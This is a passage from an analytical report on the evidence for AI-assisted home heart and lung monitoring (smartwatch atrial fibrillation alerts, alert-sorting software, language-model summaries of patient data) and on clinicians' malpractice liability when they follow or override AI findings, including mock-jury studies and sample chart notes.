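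A likely explanation is that continuous monitors pick up many short episodes, which carry less risk than the atrial fibrillation doctors find on an ordinary electrocardiogram. The mixed results of the apixaban and edoxaban trials discussed earlier are consistent with this. If this explanation is right, the short episodes a watch misses may matter less than its sensitivity suggests, at least in people who have never had a stroke.

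The gain from screening can also look smaller over a longer period. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) describes a British trial that randomized 5,040 people, average age 78, to usual care or a heart-monitoring patch mailed to them and worn for 14 days. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the patch group had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, compared with 5.4% of the usual-care group. The patch group had taken blood thinners for only about two weeks longer on average, and stroke rates were nearly the same, at 2.7% and 2.5%. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* cites an earlier patch study that found a gain of 3.0 percentage points in detection after four months. The studies differ in other ways, but usual care has more time to find the same patients in a longer trial.

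One large trial, STROKESTOP, also published in 2021, did find a small benefit. Researchers invited half of 28,768 Swedes aged 75 or 76 to be screened with a handheld recorder. After about seven years, 31.9% of those invited had died or had a stroke, a clot or serious bleeding, compared with 33.0% of the rest. Only about half of those invited took part, which would have diluted any effect. The result supports offering screening to older people, but the difference was barely significant and the trial did not test watches.

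### Tests and anxiety after an alert

In the Apple Heart Study, about half of the people who received an alert said they contacted a doctor, according to AJMC's *Giant Study Suggests Apple Watch Accurately Catches AFib*. These early, self-reported results suggest that many alerts reach a clinic even when nobody there has agreed to monitor the data.

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported in 2020 on 264 patients whose medical records mentioned an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch. Doctors reached a cardiovascular diagnosis that called for action in only 30 of them (11.4%). The other 234 visits may still have been useful, because examining a worried patient has value even when the doctor finds nothing. The study had no comparison group. It also took place soon after Apple introduced its heart features, so the share may be different now.

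In the earlier screening example, the device gave 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that every false alert leads to a $200 visit and a third of them also lead to a $400 monitor. The false alerts would then cost $66,000, or about $730 for each case the device correctly found. This estimate leaves out patients' time and anxiety, and any injury from an invasive test or a drug they did not need.

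T. Jared Bunch, a Utah cardiologist who helps lead Heartline, told TCTMD that doctors have to weigh whatever follows a device's finding against the anxiety that alerts can cause. He also said that inaccurate readings are not uncommon, though he considers watches extremely valuable for people over 65 with a higher risk of atrial fibrillation. A doctor who agrees with both points could order fewer tests for a healthy 35-year-old than for a 75-year-old with diabetes.

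### Software that sorts implant alerts

The best evidence that home data help clinicians act faster comes from implant alerts. The CONNECT trial, published in 2011, randomized 1,997 US patients with new defibrillators to remote monitoring with automatic alerts or to ordinary office visits. The median time between a medical event and a clinician's decision about it was 4.6 days with remote monitoring and 22 days with office visits. Hospital stays for heart problems averaged 3.3 days with remote monitoring and 4.0 with office visits. The trial strongly supports reading alerts, although faster decisions aren't necessarily better and the trial predates the AI software that now sorts alerts.

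Newer software is designed mainly to remove false alerts. Medtronic has reported that its AccuRhythm software, which checks recordings from the company's implanted monitors, removed about 74% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and kept about 99% of true ones. If a clinic received 1,000 such alerts and 600 were false, a share within the range found in studies of loop recorders, the software would remove about 445 false alerts and three true ones. The share of alerts that were correct would rise from 40% to 72%.

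Those three lost alerts could matter in a lawsuit because nobody at the clinic would have seen them. Whether they harmed anyone would depend on whether the same patients triggered other alerts. The reviewer would also have far more time for the remaining alerts, which might prevent more harm than the software caused. Neither Medtronic's figures nor the 2025 study comparing software with human technicians can show the net effect on patients, because both measure only how well software classified recordings.

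The Helsinki experiment with alert settings came closer to measuring safety, but staff changed the settings by hand, so the results are not evidence about AI. To show that software that sorts alerts is safe, a trial would need to randomize clinics or patients to sorted or unsorted alerts and compare missed treatment, hospital admissions and deaths.

### Remote monitoring in heart failure

Monitoring is more likely to improve health in patients with heart failure, because they often gain weight from retained fluid before they need hospital admission, so a doctor has time to adjust their drugs. Trial results have nevertheless differed sharply.

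In the US Tele-HF trial, published in 2010, recently hospitalized patients phoned an automated system every day to report their weight and symptoms, and clinicians reviewed the answers. Among 1,653 patients, 52.3% of the monitored group died or returned to the hospital within six months, compared with 51.5% of the others. Monitoring had much better results in the German TIM-HF2 trial of 1,571 patients, published in 2018. Monitored patients lost 4.88% of their days to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, compared with 6.64% for those receiving usual care, a difference of about six days a year per patient. Deaths from any cause were also about 30% less frequent in the monitored group.

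The trials differed most obviously in who responded to the readings. TIM-HF2, a German trial, sent daily readings of weight, blood pressure and heart rhythm to a center where doctors and nurses worked around the clock. The trials also enrolled different patients, so it isn't possible to say how much of the benefit came from the staffing. Still, a clinic that buys the same scales but reads the results on weekday mornings cannot assume it will get the same benefit, and its lawyers have reason to be wary of brochures that cite the German results.

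Smaller studies add little evidence. *Remote Monitoring of Chronic Critically Ill Patients after Hospital Discharge* lists a 2015 Italian trial in which monitoring reduced hospital admissions and deaths, but the trial had only 90 patients, with an average age of about 80. In *Post-hospitalization remote monitoring for patients with heart failure* (2024), Harris, Paynter and colleagues offered monitoring to patients leaving the hospital with heart failure or chronic lung disease, but did not randomize them. People who accept such an offer may be less ill or have more help at home than those who decline, so they might have done better even without monitoring.

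A system can also work well technically without making anyone healthier. Wettstein, Sedaghat-Hamedani and colleagues (2024), in *A Remote Patient Monitoring System With Feedback Mechanisms Using a Smartwatch*, gave Apple Watches to patients with a disease of the heart muscle and evaluated the 95 who completed at least a year. Most found the system easy to fit into their routine, and 71% saw a benefit in it for managing their condition. The researchers measured usability and data completeness, so the 71% reflects patients' opinions of the system rather than its effect on their health. Even though these patients finished the study and received daily reminders, sensor data were available for an average of only 78% of days.

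### The lung patch and the 65% reduction

According to GAO's report on wearables, a manufacturer said that its patch, worn by people with lung disease, could predict a medical event a week in advance. In one study of the patch (Polsky et al., 2023), the data determined when patients got a phone call to assess their risk. During the program's first year, the patients had 65% fewer hospitalizations than in the year before.

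A before-and-after comparison like this can show a large fall in admissions even if the patch does nothing. In a hypothetical group of 900 equally ill people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with sudden flare-ups, a random third go into the hospital once each year. A program enrolls the 300 who were in the hospital last year, since they seem to need it most. The next year, one in three of those 300 goes in again, so admissions fall by 67%, from 300 to 100, although nobody treated the patients differently.

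Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real patients are not equally ill, so regression alone would usually produce a smaller fall than in the example. GAO does not describe how patients came to be enrolled in the patch study, so it is impossible to say how much of the 65% was regression. From one year to the next, patients may also start a better inhaler or stop smoking, a mild winter may bring fewer infections, and the sickest may die or drop out. The phone calls may also have helped. If so, a weekly call from a nurse to every patient might have achieved much the same without a patch.

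*Technology-Enabled Self-Management of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, a Canadian trial, compared remote monitoring, self-monitoring and standard care. It had 81 patients, according to a later review, *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*. After three months, primary care visits for COPD had fallen, most clearly in the remote monitoring and standard care groups. Without the standard care group, the researchers might have credited the monitoring with the drop. By six months, they found no effect on health care use in any group.

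Controlled studies of COPD monitoring have been mostly disappointing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Telemonitoring Interventions on Severe COPD Exacerbations* found that five of 22 studies reported significantly fewer hospitalizations. Three of 13 reported significantly fewer emergency visits, and none of the seven that reported deaths found a change. These counts may understate the benefit, because small trials can miss a real effect. One of the more encouraging studies, *Efficacy of multiparametric telemonitoring on respiratory outcomes in elderly people with COPD*, was a randomized trial of 99 patients. Its results suggested fewer flare-ups and hospitalizations, but the researchers wanted a larger trial to confirm them. Some COPD monitoring programs may well work, but a 65% reduction would be far out of line with this record, and a clinic should not present it to patients as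 the benefit they can expect.

### AI summaries of a year of data

Most trials of watches and implants concern single alerts. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model condenses a year of readings. They recruited 16 health professionals in heart rehabilitation and exercise counseling, who had an average of nine years' experience. Twelve of them regularly used patient-generated health data.

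Each participant reviewed six invented patients on a dashboard with charts of physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep. For three patients, the dashboard also showed summaries written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model already old by 2026. The order of the two conditions, with and without summaries, was random. Participants spent about five to seven minutes on each patient and adjusted a draft exercise plan, then rated their confidence in it. Afterwards they tried a chat tool that answered questions about the data and drew graphs on request.

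Many participants started with the summary and then looked at particular charts to confirm it, instead of scanning all the charts first. One was glad not to have to make "a summary in my head". Fifteen of the 16 said the summaries helped with the volume of data, and several thought they would be most useful in a short appointment. Reading this way is risky because a clinician who uses the charts only to confirm the summary has little reason to open a chart that the summary leaves out.

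The measured differences were small, and none that the researchers tested between the two conditions was statistically significant.

| Measure | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (lower is easier) | 24.53 | 27.40 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 90.63 | 85.94 |
| Confidence in the plan, out of 5 | 4.38 | 4.27 |

Pakianathan and colleagues describe the drop in workload as about 3.9 points, but their averages differ by only 2.87. The study had 16 participants and no strict time limit, so it could easily have missed a real saving. It also does not support vendors who claim that summaries have been proved to reduce clinicians' workload.

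Participants worried about relying too much on the summaries. One feared that clinicians would trust a recommendation completely and stop thinking about it. Another feared that the tools would make sports scientists lazier, and that participant also said they might skip the raw data altogether with the chat tool. Average trust in the summaries was 4.27 out of 5, and participants who trusted a summary more tended to be more confident in their plan (a correlation of 0.46). This correlation does not show that trust made anyone careless, and the researchers could not tell whether the confidence was justified because they had no correct plan to compare the answers with.

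To check the model's arithmetic, the researchers used the same model and data after the sessions to generate 35 new summaries, then compared 184 averages in them with the true values. The mean deviation was 3.96% and the median was 0.47%. A gap like that usually means that most figures are nearly exact and a few are badly wrong. For example, nine figures off by 0.5% and one off by 35% would give almost the same mean and median.

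Minutes of moderate and vigorous exercise were off by more than 10% on average, compared with less than 1% for blood pressure and sleep duration. A 10% error can matter when the summary compares a patient with a guideline. Someone who exercises for 150 minutes a week meets the World Health Organization's minimum for moderate activity, but a summary that reported 135 minutes would put them below it.

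A summary can contain correct averages and still be wrong. One participant noticed that a summary had put a patient in a stage of high blood pressure although the readings were below the cutoff. Blood pressure averages were among the most accurate in the later check, but that check compared only numbers, so it would not have caught the wrong label. It also did not test whether the summaries left out anything important.

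The study provides very little evidence about real patients. Software generated the data, which had none of the gaps, faulty readings or readings from shared cuffs found in practice, and no patient was waiting in the room for an answer. Participants planned exercise, where mistakes seldom cause immediate harm. Pakianathan and colleagues state that they explored professionals' views and did not test clinical performance. In court, the study would be fair evidence that clinicians may read the summary first and check selectively, but not that summaries make care safer or more dangerous.

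### What happens when the software is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, only by showing clinicians some wrong answers. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti did this in an old but closely relevant experiment for home monitoring, reported in 2003. They had 30 doctors training in internal medicine read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer was right, its interpretation raised the share of findings the doctors read correctly from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 57% to 48%, although that drop could have been due to chance.

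The software had a clearer effect on the specific mistakes the doctors made. When it was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time if they could see its answer, and 35% of the time if they could not. So the software helped overall but also led the doctors into particular errors. Both findings would be relevant if a clinician had accepted a false reading from a heart monitor, because they suggest that the mistake is common, although they do not show that it was reasonable.

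Explaining an AI model's output may not be enough to stop clinicians from following it when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by about three percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by about 11 with a deliberately biased one. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

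Pakianathan and colleagues recommend warning clinicians that AI can make mistakes and letting them click on a sentence in a summary to highlight the data behind it. A link to the readings is probably more useful than a colored X-ray, because a clinician can check an average blood pressure directly. But neither their study nor the two experiments tested such links or clinicians working through a long queue of alerts from home monitors, so an expert could not reliably use these results to estimate how often a device clinic's staff accept a false alert.

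### What an expert witness could fairly say about benefit

An expert can start by separating what each study measured. A dash means that the outcome was not a main question of the study.

| Study | More disease found | More treatment | Faster action | Better health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQUAL (watch) | Yes | Yes | – | Too small to tell |
| LOOP (implanted monitor) | Yes | Yes | – | Not clearly |
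| AMALFI (mailed patch) | Slightly | Slightly | – | No fewer strokes |
| CONNECT (defibrillator alerts) | – | – | Yes | Shorter hospital stays |
| Tele-HF (automated phone reports) | – | – | – | No |
| TIM-HF2 (staffed center) | – | – | – | Yes |
| Pakianathan and colleagues (AI summaries) | – | – | – | – |

Suppose a 75-year-old man has a stroke, and his family says the clinic should have offered him a watch. Their expert could fairly testify that a watch with prompt professional review finds about four times as many new cases of atrial fibrillation in six months among patients like him, but could not cite EQUAL to show that a watch would have prevented the stroke. The clinic's expert could say that LOOP did not show a significant reduction in strokes, but should not claim that LOOP proved monitoring useless.

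The screening trials are less relevant when a patient already had a reason to be monitored. The woman in the invented stroke case was in a monitoring program because she had fainted. Whether screening healthy people prevents strokes has little to do with whether someone should have read her alert. An expert would do better to discuss her age, her other risks, the length of the episode and the known effects of blood thinners in similar patients.

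The expert should also ask whether the product worked as well in ordinary use as in the study. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a neural network that detected atrial fibrillation from Apple Watch data with 98% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity in patients being treated to restore a normal rhythm. Both figures fell to about 68% among outpatients who reported having the condition, so an expert who gave a jury only the higher figures would mislead them.

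The EQUAL results appeared in January 2026, so they cannot establish the standard of care for 2024, which depends on what a competent doctor should have known at the time. They might still help to establish causation by showing what a watch would probably have detected that year.

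## Following or overriding an AI finding

After opening an alert, a clinician has to decide whether to believe it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzed a similar decision, in which a doctor accepts or rejects a treatment recommended by software. There was hardly any case law on medical AI at the time. According to MedTech Dive, the paper's main conclusion was that a doctor who gives nonstandard care on the software's advice may be liable if the patient is injured, because current law protects doctors who follow the standard of care. That gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, even when its advice is better.

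An alert from a home monitor usually reports a finding and leaves treatment to the clinician, who can often check the finding first. The chance to check matters in most of the cases below.

### Four cases

Suppose a clinic gives a 73-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes a chest patch that records his heart rhythm at home. The software sends an alert for atrial fibrillation. His doctor can follow the alert and prescribe a blood thinner, or override it by closing it without treating him.

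| | Doctor prescribes a blood thinner | Doctor closes the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right | Usually no injury. If he bleeds, the doctor has a good defense. | He may have a stroke. Liability depends on why the doctor closed the alert. |
| Software is wrong | He may bleed. Liability is likely if nobody checked the tracing. | The decision causes no injury, so he has no claim. |

If the software is right and the doctor follows it and prescribes the drug, the man may still bleed, because bleeding is a known side effect. The doctor's defense is that competent colleagues would have prescribed the same drug to a man with the same risk of stroke.

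If a doctor overrides a correct alert about an irregular heart rhythm and the patient has a stroke, the patient's lawyer will ask what the doctor looked at. A doctor who closed the alert without opening the tracing would be hard to defend. The defense is stronger if the doctor studied the tracing and mistook the rhythm for harmless early beats, provided an expert can testify that a competent doctor might have read it the same way.

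Blaming the software is a weak defense for a doctor who follows an incorrect AI finding. For example, if the software misreads a tracing from a heart-monitoring patch, the doctor could have read the tracing before prescribing a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient's claim is weaker if a cardiologist did read the tracing and made an understandable mistake.

A doctor who overrides a false alert will almost never face a claim, even after closing it without reading it. This can encourage doctors to dismiss alerts unread. In a practice where two thirds of alerts are false, a doctor who ignores them all will be right most of the time but will miss every true alert, and one of those patients could have a stroke.

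Software can also be wrong by failing to send an alert. If a patient complains of palpitations and the doctor reassures him because his monitoring patch has sent no alert, the doctor is treating the lack of an alert as a finding that nothing is wrong. If that finding is wrong, the doctor would have to explain why it outweighed the symptoms.

### Unusual advice and reliable tools

Price and colleagues' conclusion applies most directly when home-monitoring software recommends a treatment. Suppose software tracks a heart failure patient's weight and pulse and recommends three times the usual dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. If her doctor prescribes that dose and her kidneys fail, an expert can testify that competent doctors do not prescribe that much. If the doctor keeps to the usual dose and the patient ends up in the hospital, the doctor has a good defense even if the software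 was right.

Ignoring a reliable tool may become legally riskier as the profession relies more on such tools. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. The change may be slow because many courts protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of the profession. A doctor who keeps to older methods may therefore be safe from liability for years after most colleagues have adopted newer ones. The change will probably also happen one tool at a time, as experts testify about what competent doctors do with each.

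Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for now is "as a confirmatory tool". This advice is sensible for a drug recommendation but hard to apply to an alert, which often arrives before the clinician has formed an opinion to confirm. When the clinic prescribed the monitor, competent practice already includes looking at its alerts, so a doctor who ignores one risks liability now, whatever courts later decide about AI.

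### How the public and doctors judge the decision

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the 2019 analysis on 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which software recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and added Germans, using data from 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while a US jury chooses between experts hired by each side. In the story, the hospital's standard software recommended a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants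 rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

The table groups the average ratings by the care the patient received.

| Care given, and the software's advice | US public (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, as advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard care, against advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
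| Nonstandard care, as advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard care, against advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

Among the US participants, the software's support raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whether the care was standard or nonstandard. Giving standard care raised it by 0.29. The difference between those two effects could easily be chance, but the public clearly gave weight to the software's advice. A doctor who gave standard care against that advice was rated lower than one who gave the same care in line with it, although existing law would normally protect both.

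Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI, but their results support a narrower claim about the attitudes jurors may bring to court. The participants heard no experts and did not deliberate, and a judge can dismiss a weak case before any jury hears it. The study also excluded nearly half of the 2,291 Americans who took part, because they did not finish or failed attention checks, and courts cannot screen jurors that strictly. Even the lowest average US rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants leaned toward calling every decision reasonable.

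The experiment is the closest available evidence on how jurors judge a doctor who follows bad advice, but it involved a hospital's own software. Jurors might be less forgiving of a doctor who changed a drug dose because of an app on the patient's phone.

### When the software caught what the doctor missed

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues studied the case doctors probably fear most, in which the software was right and the doctor overrode it. Their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, involved 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Each participant considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan.

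The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, one of which didn't involve AI. In the other four, the software had either found the abnormality or missed it, as the radiologist had, and some participants were also told how often the software made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) report these results for the brain bleed.

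| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The software also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The software also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The software found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the software had found the cancer, again a higher share than when the software had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every condition, so the differences measure how much a correct alert hurt the defense.

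Agreeing with the software gave the radiologist little protection. The gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, since each group had about 130 people if the researchers divided participants evenly. The fact that software missed the same thing is unlikely to win a doctor much sympathy.

Information about errors helped radiologists more. When the radiologist and the software had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the software's negative results were wrong cut support for the patient from half to a third. This may be because a bleed seems hard to find if software that is rarely wrong missed it. Bernstein reports that knowing the error rate also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the software. The relevant error rate in that case is the share of positive alerts that are false, or 100% minus the positive predictive value.

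A clinic that overrides alerts should therefore know this figure for its own patients. It was 69% in the earlier example of a general practice. The figure would show a jury why the doctor doubted the alert, but it is much more helpful to a doctor who checked the alert before overriding it than to one who did not.

### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that software had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

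AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a study that compared two versions of a malpractice case. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the software's flag, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the software and again after seeing the flag, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (53%) did. One sentence in the article states the result backwards, but the counts are clear.

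Penn State says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figure calculated from the counts is 41%. The difference of about 22 percentage points is still large, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

The second reading did not help this patient, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for being careful. They had learned that radiologists must use the skill "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances", but not what radiologists ordinarily do with an AI flag. In a real trial, experts would argue about that. If double reading became common, a radiologist who read a scan only once might face a greater risk of liability than before. The study also does not show whether a double reading would help when the software misses the abnormality.

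A cardiologist could copy part of this method by reading a tracing before looking at the software's label. But an alert usually prompts the clinician to open the tracing, so a fully independent first reading is rarely possible. The nurses in the EQUAL trial had roughly 220 tracings to review for every new diagnosis, and reading each one twice would have been a poor use of their time. It would make more sense to reserve a second, independent reading for urgent alerts that the first reader wants to override.

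### Why wearable alerts may be different

A radiologist is a specialist who reads the complete scan and has the software as a second reader, whereas a family doctor responding to a watch alert may have only the alert and no heart tracing. Jurors might forgive that doctor for misinterpreting the alert but still ask why nobody ordered an electrocardiogram.

Jurors may also have their own experience with smartwatches. A juror whose watch has mistaken a bumpy bus ride for exercise may doubt its medical alerts, while one whose relative went to the hospital because of an alert may trust them too much. Few jurors have comparable experience with software that reads brain scans.

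In the radiology experiments, the doctor rejected an AI flag. In home monitoring, a clinician may never have opened the alert, or may have opened it four days later among fifty others. Jurors could see that delay or failure to open the alert as worse than a mistaken reading, or they could blame the clinic for giving one nurse too much work. The patient may also have seen the alert and decided not to call. None of these mock-jury experiments tested such facts, so the 73% figure should not be treated as a cardiologist's chance of losing a case after overriding a watch alert.

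The experiments offer some guidance about the direction of the risk. When software correctly found a problem and the doctor rejected its warning, the patient's lawyer can show jurors that warning. This is likely to be persuasive whether the warning came from a scanner or a chest patch, though the size of the effect could be quite different between the two.

### Does too much blame fall on the doctor?

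According to Bettelheim, a 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum* argues that "responsibility unduly shifts" to the doctor because people see the doctor as controlling the technology. It also notes that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Christopher Myers, a business school professor who co-wrote the viewpoint, is quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describing the burden on physicians as "almost superhuman", since they have to use AI to avoid mistakes and also recognize when the AI is mistaken.

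The experiments by Bernstein and colleagues fit this argument but do not prove it. Participants judged a lawsuit against a radiologist and could not assign any of the blame to a hospital or a software company. A finding that people blame doctors also does not show that they blame them too much, because that depends on what the doctor could have done.

For home data, the argument for limiting a doctor's liability is persuasive when software gives a risk score but hides the readings behind it, because the doctor is then responsible for a judgment that nobody outside the company can check. The argument is much weaker when the doctor could open the tracing with one click and does not. A clinic can improve its doctors' legal position by buying software that shows the underlying readings and giving the doctors time to look at them.

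### What doctors fear

Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians. The researchers showed them a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses, and asked how they would use it in a large hospital.

Several of the physicians' fears concerned the software's record of their actions, which could become evidence in a lawsuit. They were used to clicking on safety warnings in electronic records to confirm they had reviewed the risks. They did not know whether clicking on an AI recommendation would count as the same kind of confirmation, and this uncertainty would lead them to avoid the tool. One worried about checking a feedback box and then being sued after a bad outcome. Another would give the tool only text copied from the medical notes.

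One physician did not want to be liable for failing to report the tool's errors, and would email the medical director instead of using its feedback button. That is reasonable if the director acts on the email. In home monitoring, a clinician who notices repeated false alerts and tells nobody leaves colleagues with the same problem. The clinic could reduce the fear of liability by stating in its policy who receives such reports and what happens to them.

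Almost all of the physicians wanted to consult a colleague about the AI's advice and document the conversation. The physician quoted in the paper's title would feel much safer after speaking to the patient's endocrinologist. A specialist's opinion is useful evidence of competent practice but does not guarantee protection from liability. Another participant had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted a colleague, departed from the guidelines and was held liable for the patient's injury.

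All but one of the physicians interviewed said they would make an initial decision, check it against guidelines, and consult the AI last. This resembles the double reading that mock jurors favored, but the physicians were describing how they would like to work, and a busy clinic may not allow it. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and nobody discussed wearables. The interviews are good evidence of what worries some doctors, but they cannot show how common those worries are or whether court decisions would bear them out.

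### Testing out of fear

A doctor who doubts an alert but fears a lawsuit can order another test. Bernstein told Axios he was concerned about more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that protect the doctor more than they help the patient. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says in Penn State's account that doctors have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients go through anxiety and extra scans as a result. Both concerns are plausible, but the experiments measured jurors' opinions, not the number of tests doctors ordered.

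The first test after an alert is often medically justified. Suppose the 288 patients with alerts in the general-practice illustration have further tests, each with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and that each test's errors are independent of earlier ones.

| Results so far | Patients with the condition | Patients without it | Chance of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 90 | 198 | 31% |
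| Alert, then one negative test | 9 | 194 | 4% |
| Alert, then two negative tests | About 1 | 190 | 0.5% |

The first test greatly reduces the uncertainty. The second may still be worthwhile for a 76-year-old with diabetes, but a third would be hard to justify for a healthy 35-year-old. Real tests provide more overlapping information than this example assumes. A ten-second electrocardiogram can miss atrial fibrillation that comes and goes, so a single patch worn for two weeks may be more useful than several short recordings.

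Extra testing also protects the doctor less than it may seem to, because a doctor who orders a scan must read the result, follow up on unexpected findings, and answer for injuries that an unnecessary procedure causes. If competent colleagues would have stopped after the patch, an expert can defend the decision to stop, especially if the doctor recorded the reason at the time.

### Laws that require human review

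Some states now require clinicians to review AI output in certain situations. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's medical record. They must tell patients that they use AI and review all records created with it in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. One physician whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed preferred not to mention the tool to patients, but withholding that information could break the law in Texas.

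The review requirement seems to cover an AI summary that goes into a Texas patient's chart. It is less clear whether it covers a watch alert, because the software may have analyzed sensor readings that never entered the medical record. A cautious clinic would apply the requirement to both.

Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Clinics can leave these out if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law would cover an AI-written message that explains a patient's home blood pressure readings, but it does not require a doctor to review the software's alerts.

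Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that prohibits AI therapy (AJMC, 2026). It also bars licensed therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans unless they review and approve them. The law is relevant to a therapist whose software uses a patient's sleep data, but has little to do with heart monitors.

Medical boards can also discipline doctors under their general rules on competence and record-keeping, even if those rules don't mention AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose guidance doesn't bind individual boards, advised physicians in 2024 to document why they depart from an AI recommendation. It also warned that following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care.

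Breaking one of these rules does not automatically decide a malpractice case. Depending on the state, a court may treat the violation of a safety law as negligence in itself or only as evidence of it, and the patient must still prove that the violation caused the injury. Complying also gives a doctor only limited protection. If a doctor clicks "reviewed" on 80 summaries in four minutes, a lawyer can use that record of review to show that the doctor spent an average of three seconds on each.

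### What to write in the chart

A useful note shows a later reader what the clinician knew, how they checked the alert, and why they acted. The two notes below are examples for a clinic to adapt to its own patients and rules.

For an alert that the doctor accepts:

> March 4, 10:20 a.m.: A patch alert for possible atrial fibrillation was received March 3 at 9:40 p.m. (software version 4.2). I read the full tracing, which showed an irregular rhythm without P waves for 52 minutes at a rate of 110–130. I phoned the patient at 10:35. He reported palpitations last night but no chest pain, fainting, weakness or trouble speaking. A 12-lead electrocardiogram at 2 p.m. confirmed atrial fibrillation. He is 73 and has high blood pressure and diabetes, with no previous major bleeding. His kidney function and blood count were normal on February 12. We discussed stroke and bleeding risks, and he chose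 to start apixaban. He knows when to call 911. A visit is booked for March 18.

For an alert that the doctor overrides:

> March 4, 11:05 a.m. We received a patch alert for possible atrial fibrillation at 8:15 a.m. today (software version 4.2). I read the full four-minute tracing. It shows P waves before the regular beats, frequent early beats and some movement artifact. I do not think this is atrial fibrillation. I phoned the patient at 11:15. She was gardening and felt well. She has had no previous stroke. I am not prescribing a blood thinner on this evidence. She will wear the patch for the remaining nine days. I will read the final report by March 16 and phone her with the result. She will call us if she has palpitations, and 911 if she faints or has chest pain or signs of a stroke.

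The second note gives a medical reason for disagreeing with the software, which is much more useful than "false alert" or "AI error". It also commits the doctor to reading the final report by March 16, so the note will help the patient's lawyer if nobody does.

The clinician should write the note before the outcome is known and put the true date on any later addition. A clinician who read the tracing before seeing the software's label can record that, but a template that adds this sentence to every note would soon add it to one where it is false.

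Writing notes this long for every alert is impractical. At two minutes each, notes for 50 alerts a day would take an hour and forty minutes. For a routine alert caused by a loose patch, "Tracing viewed, artifact only, patient told to replace patch" is probably enough. Staff can save the longer notes for urgent alerts, decisions to start or stop a drug, and cases where the clinician overrides a finding that could be dangerous if true.

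## When the employer, device maker or software company is liable

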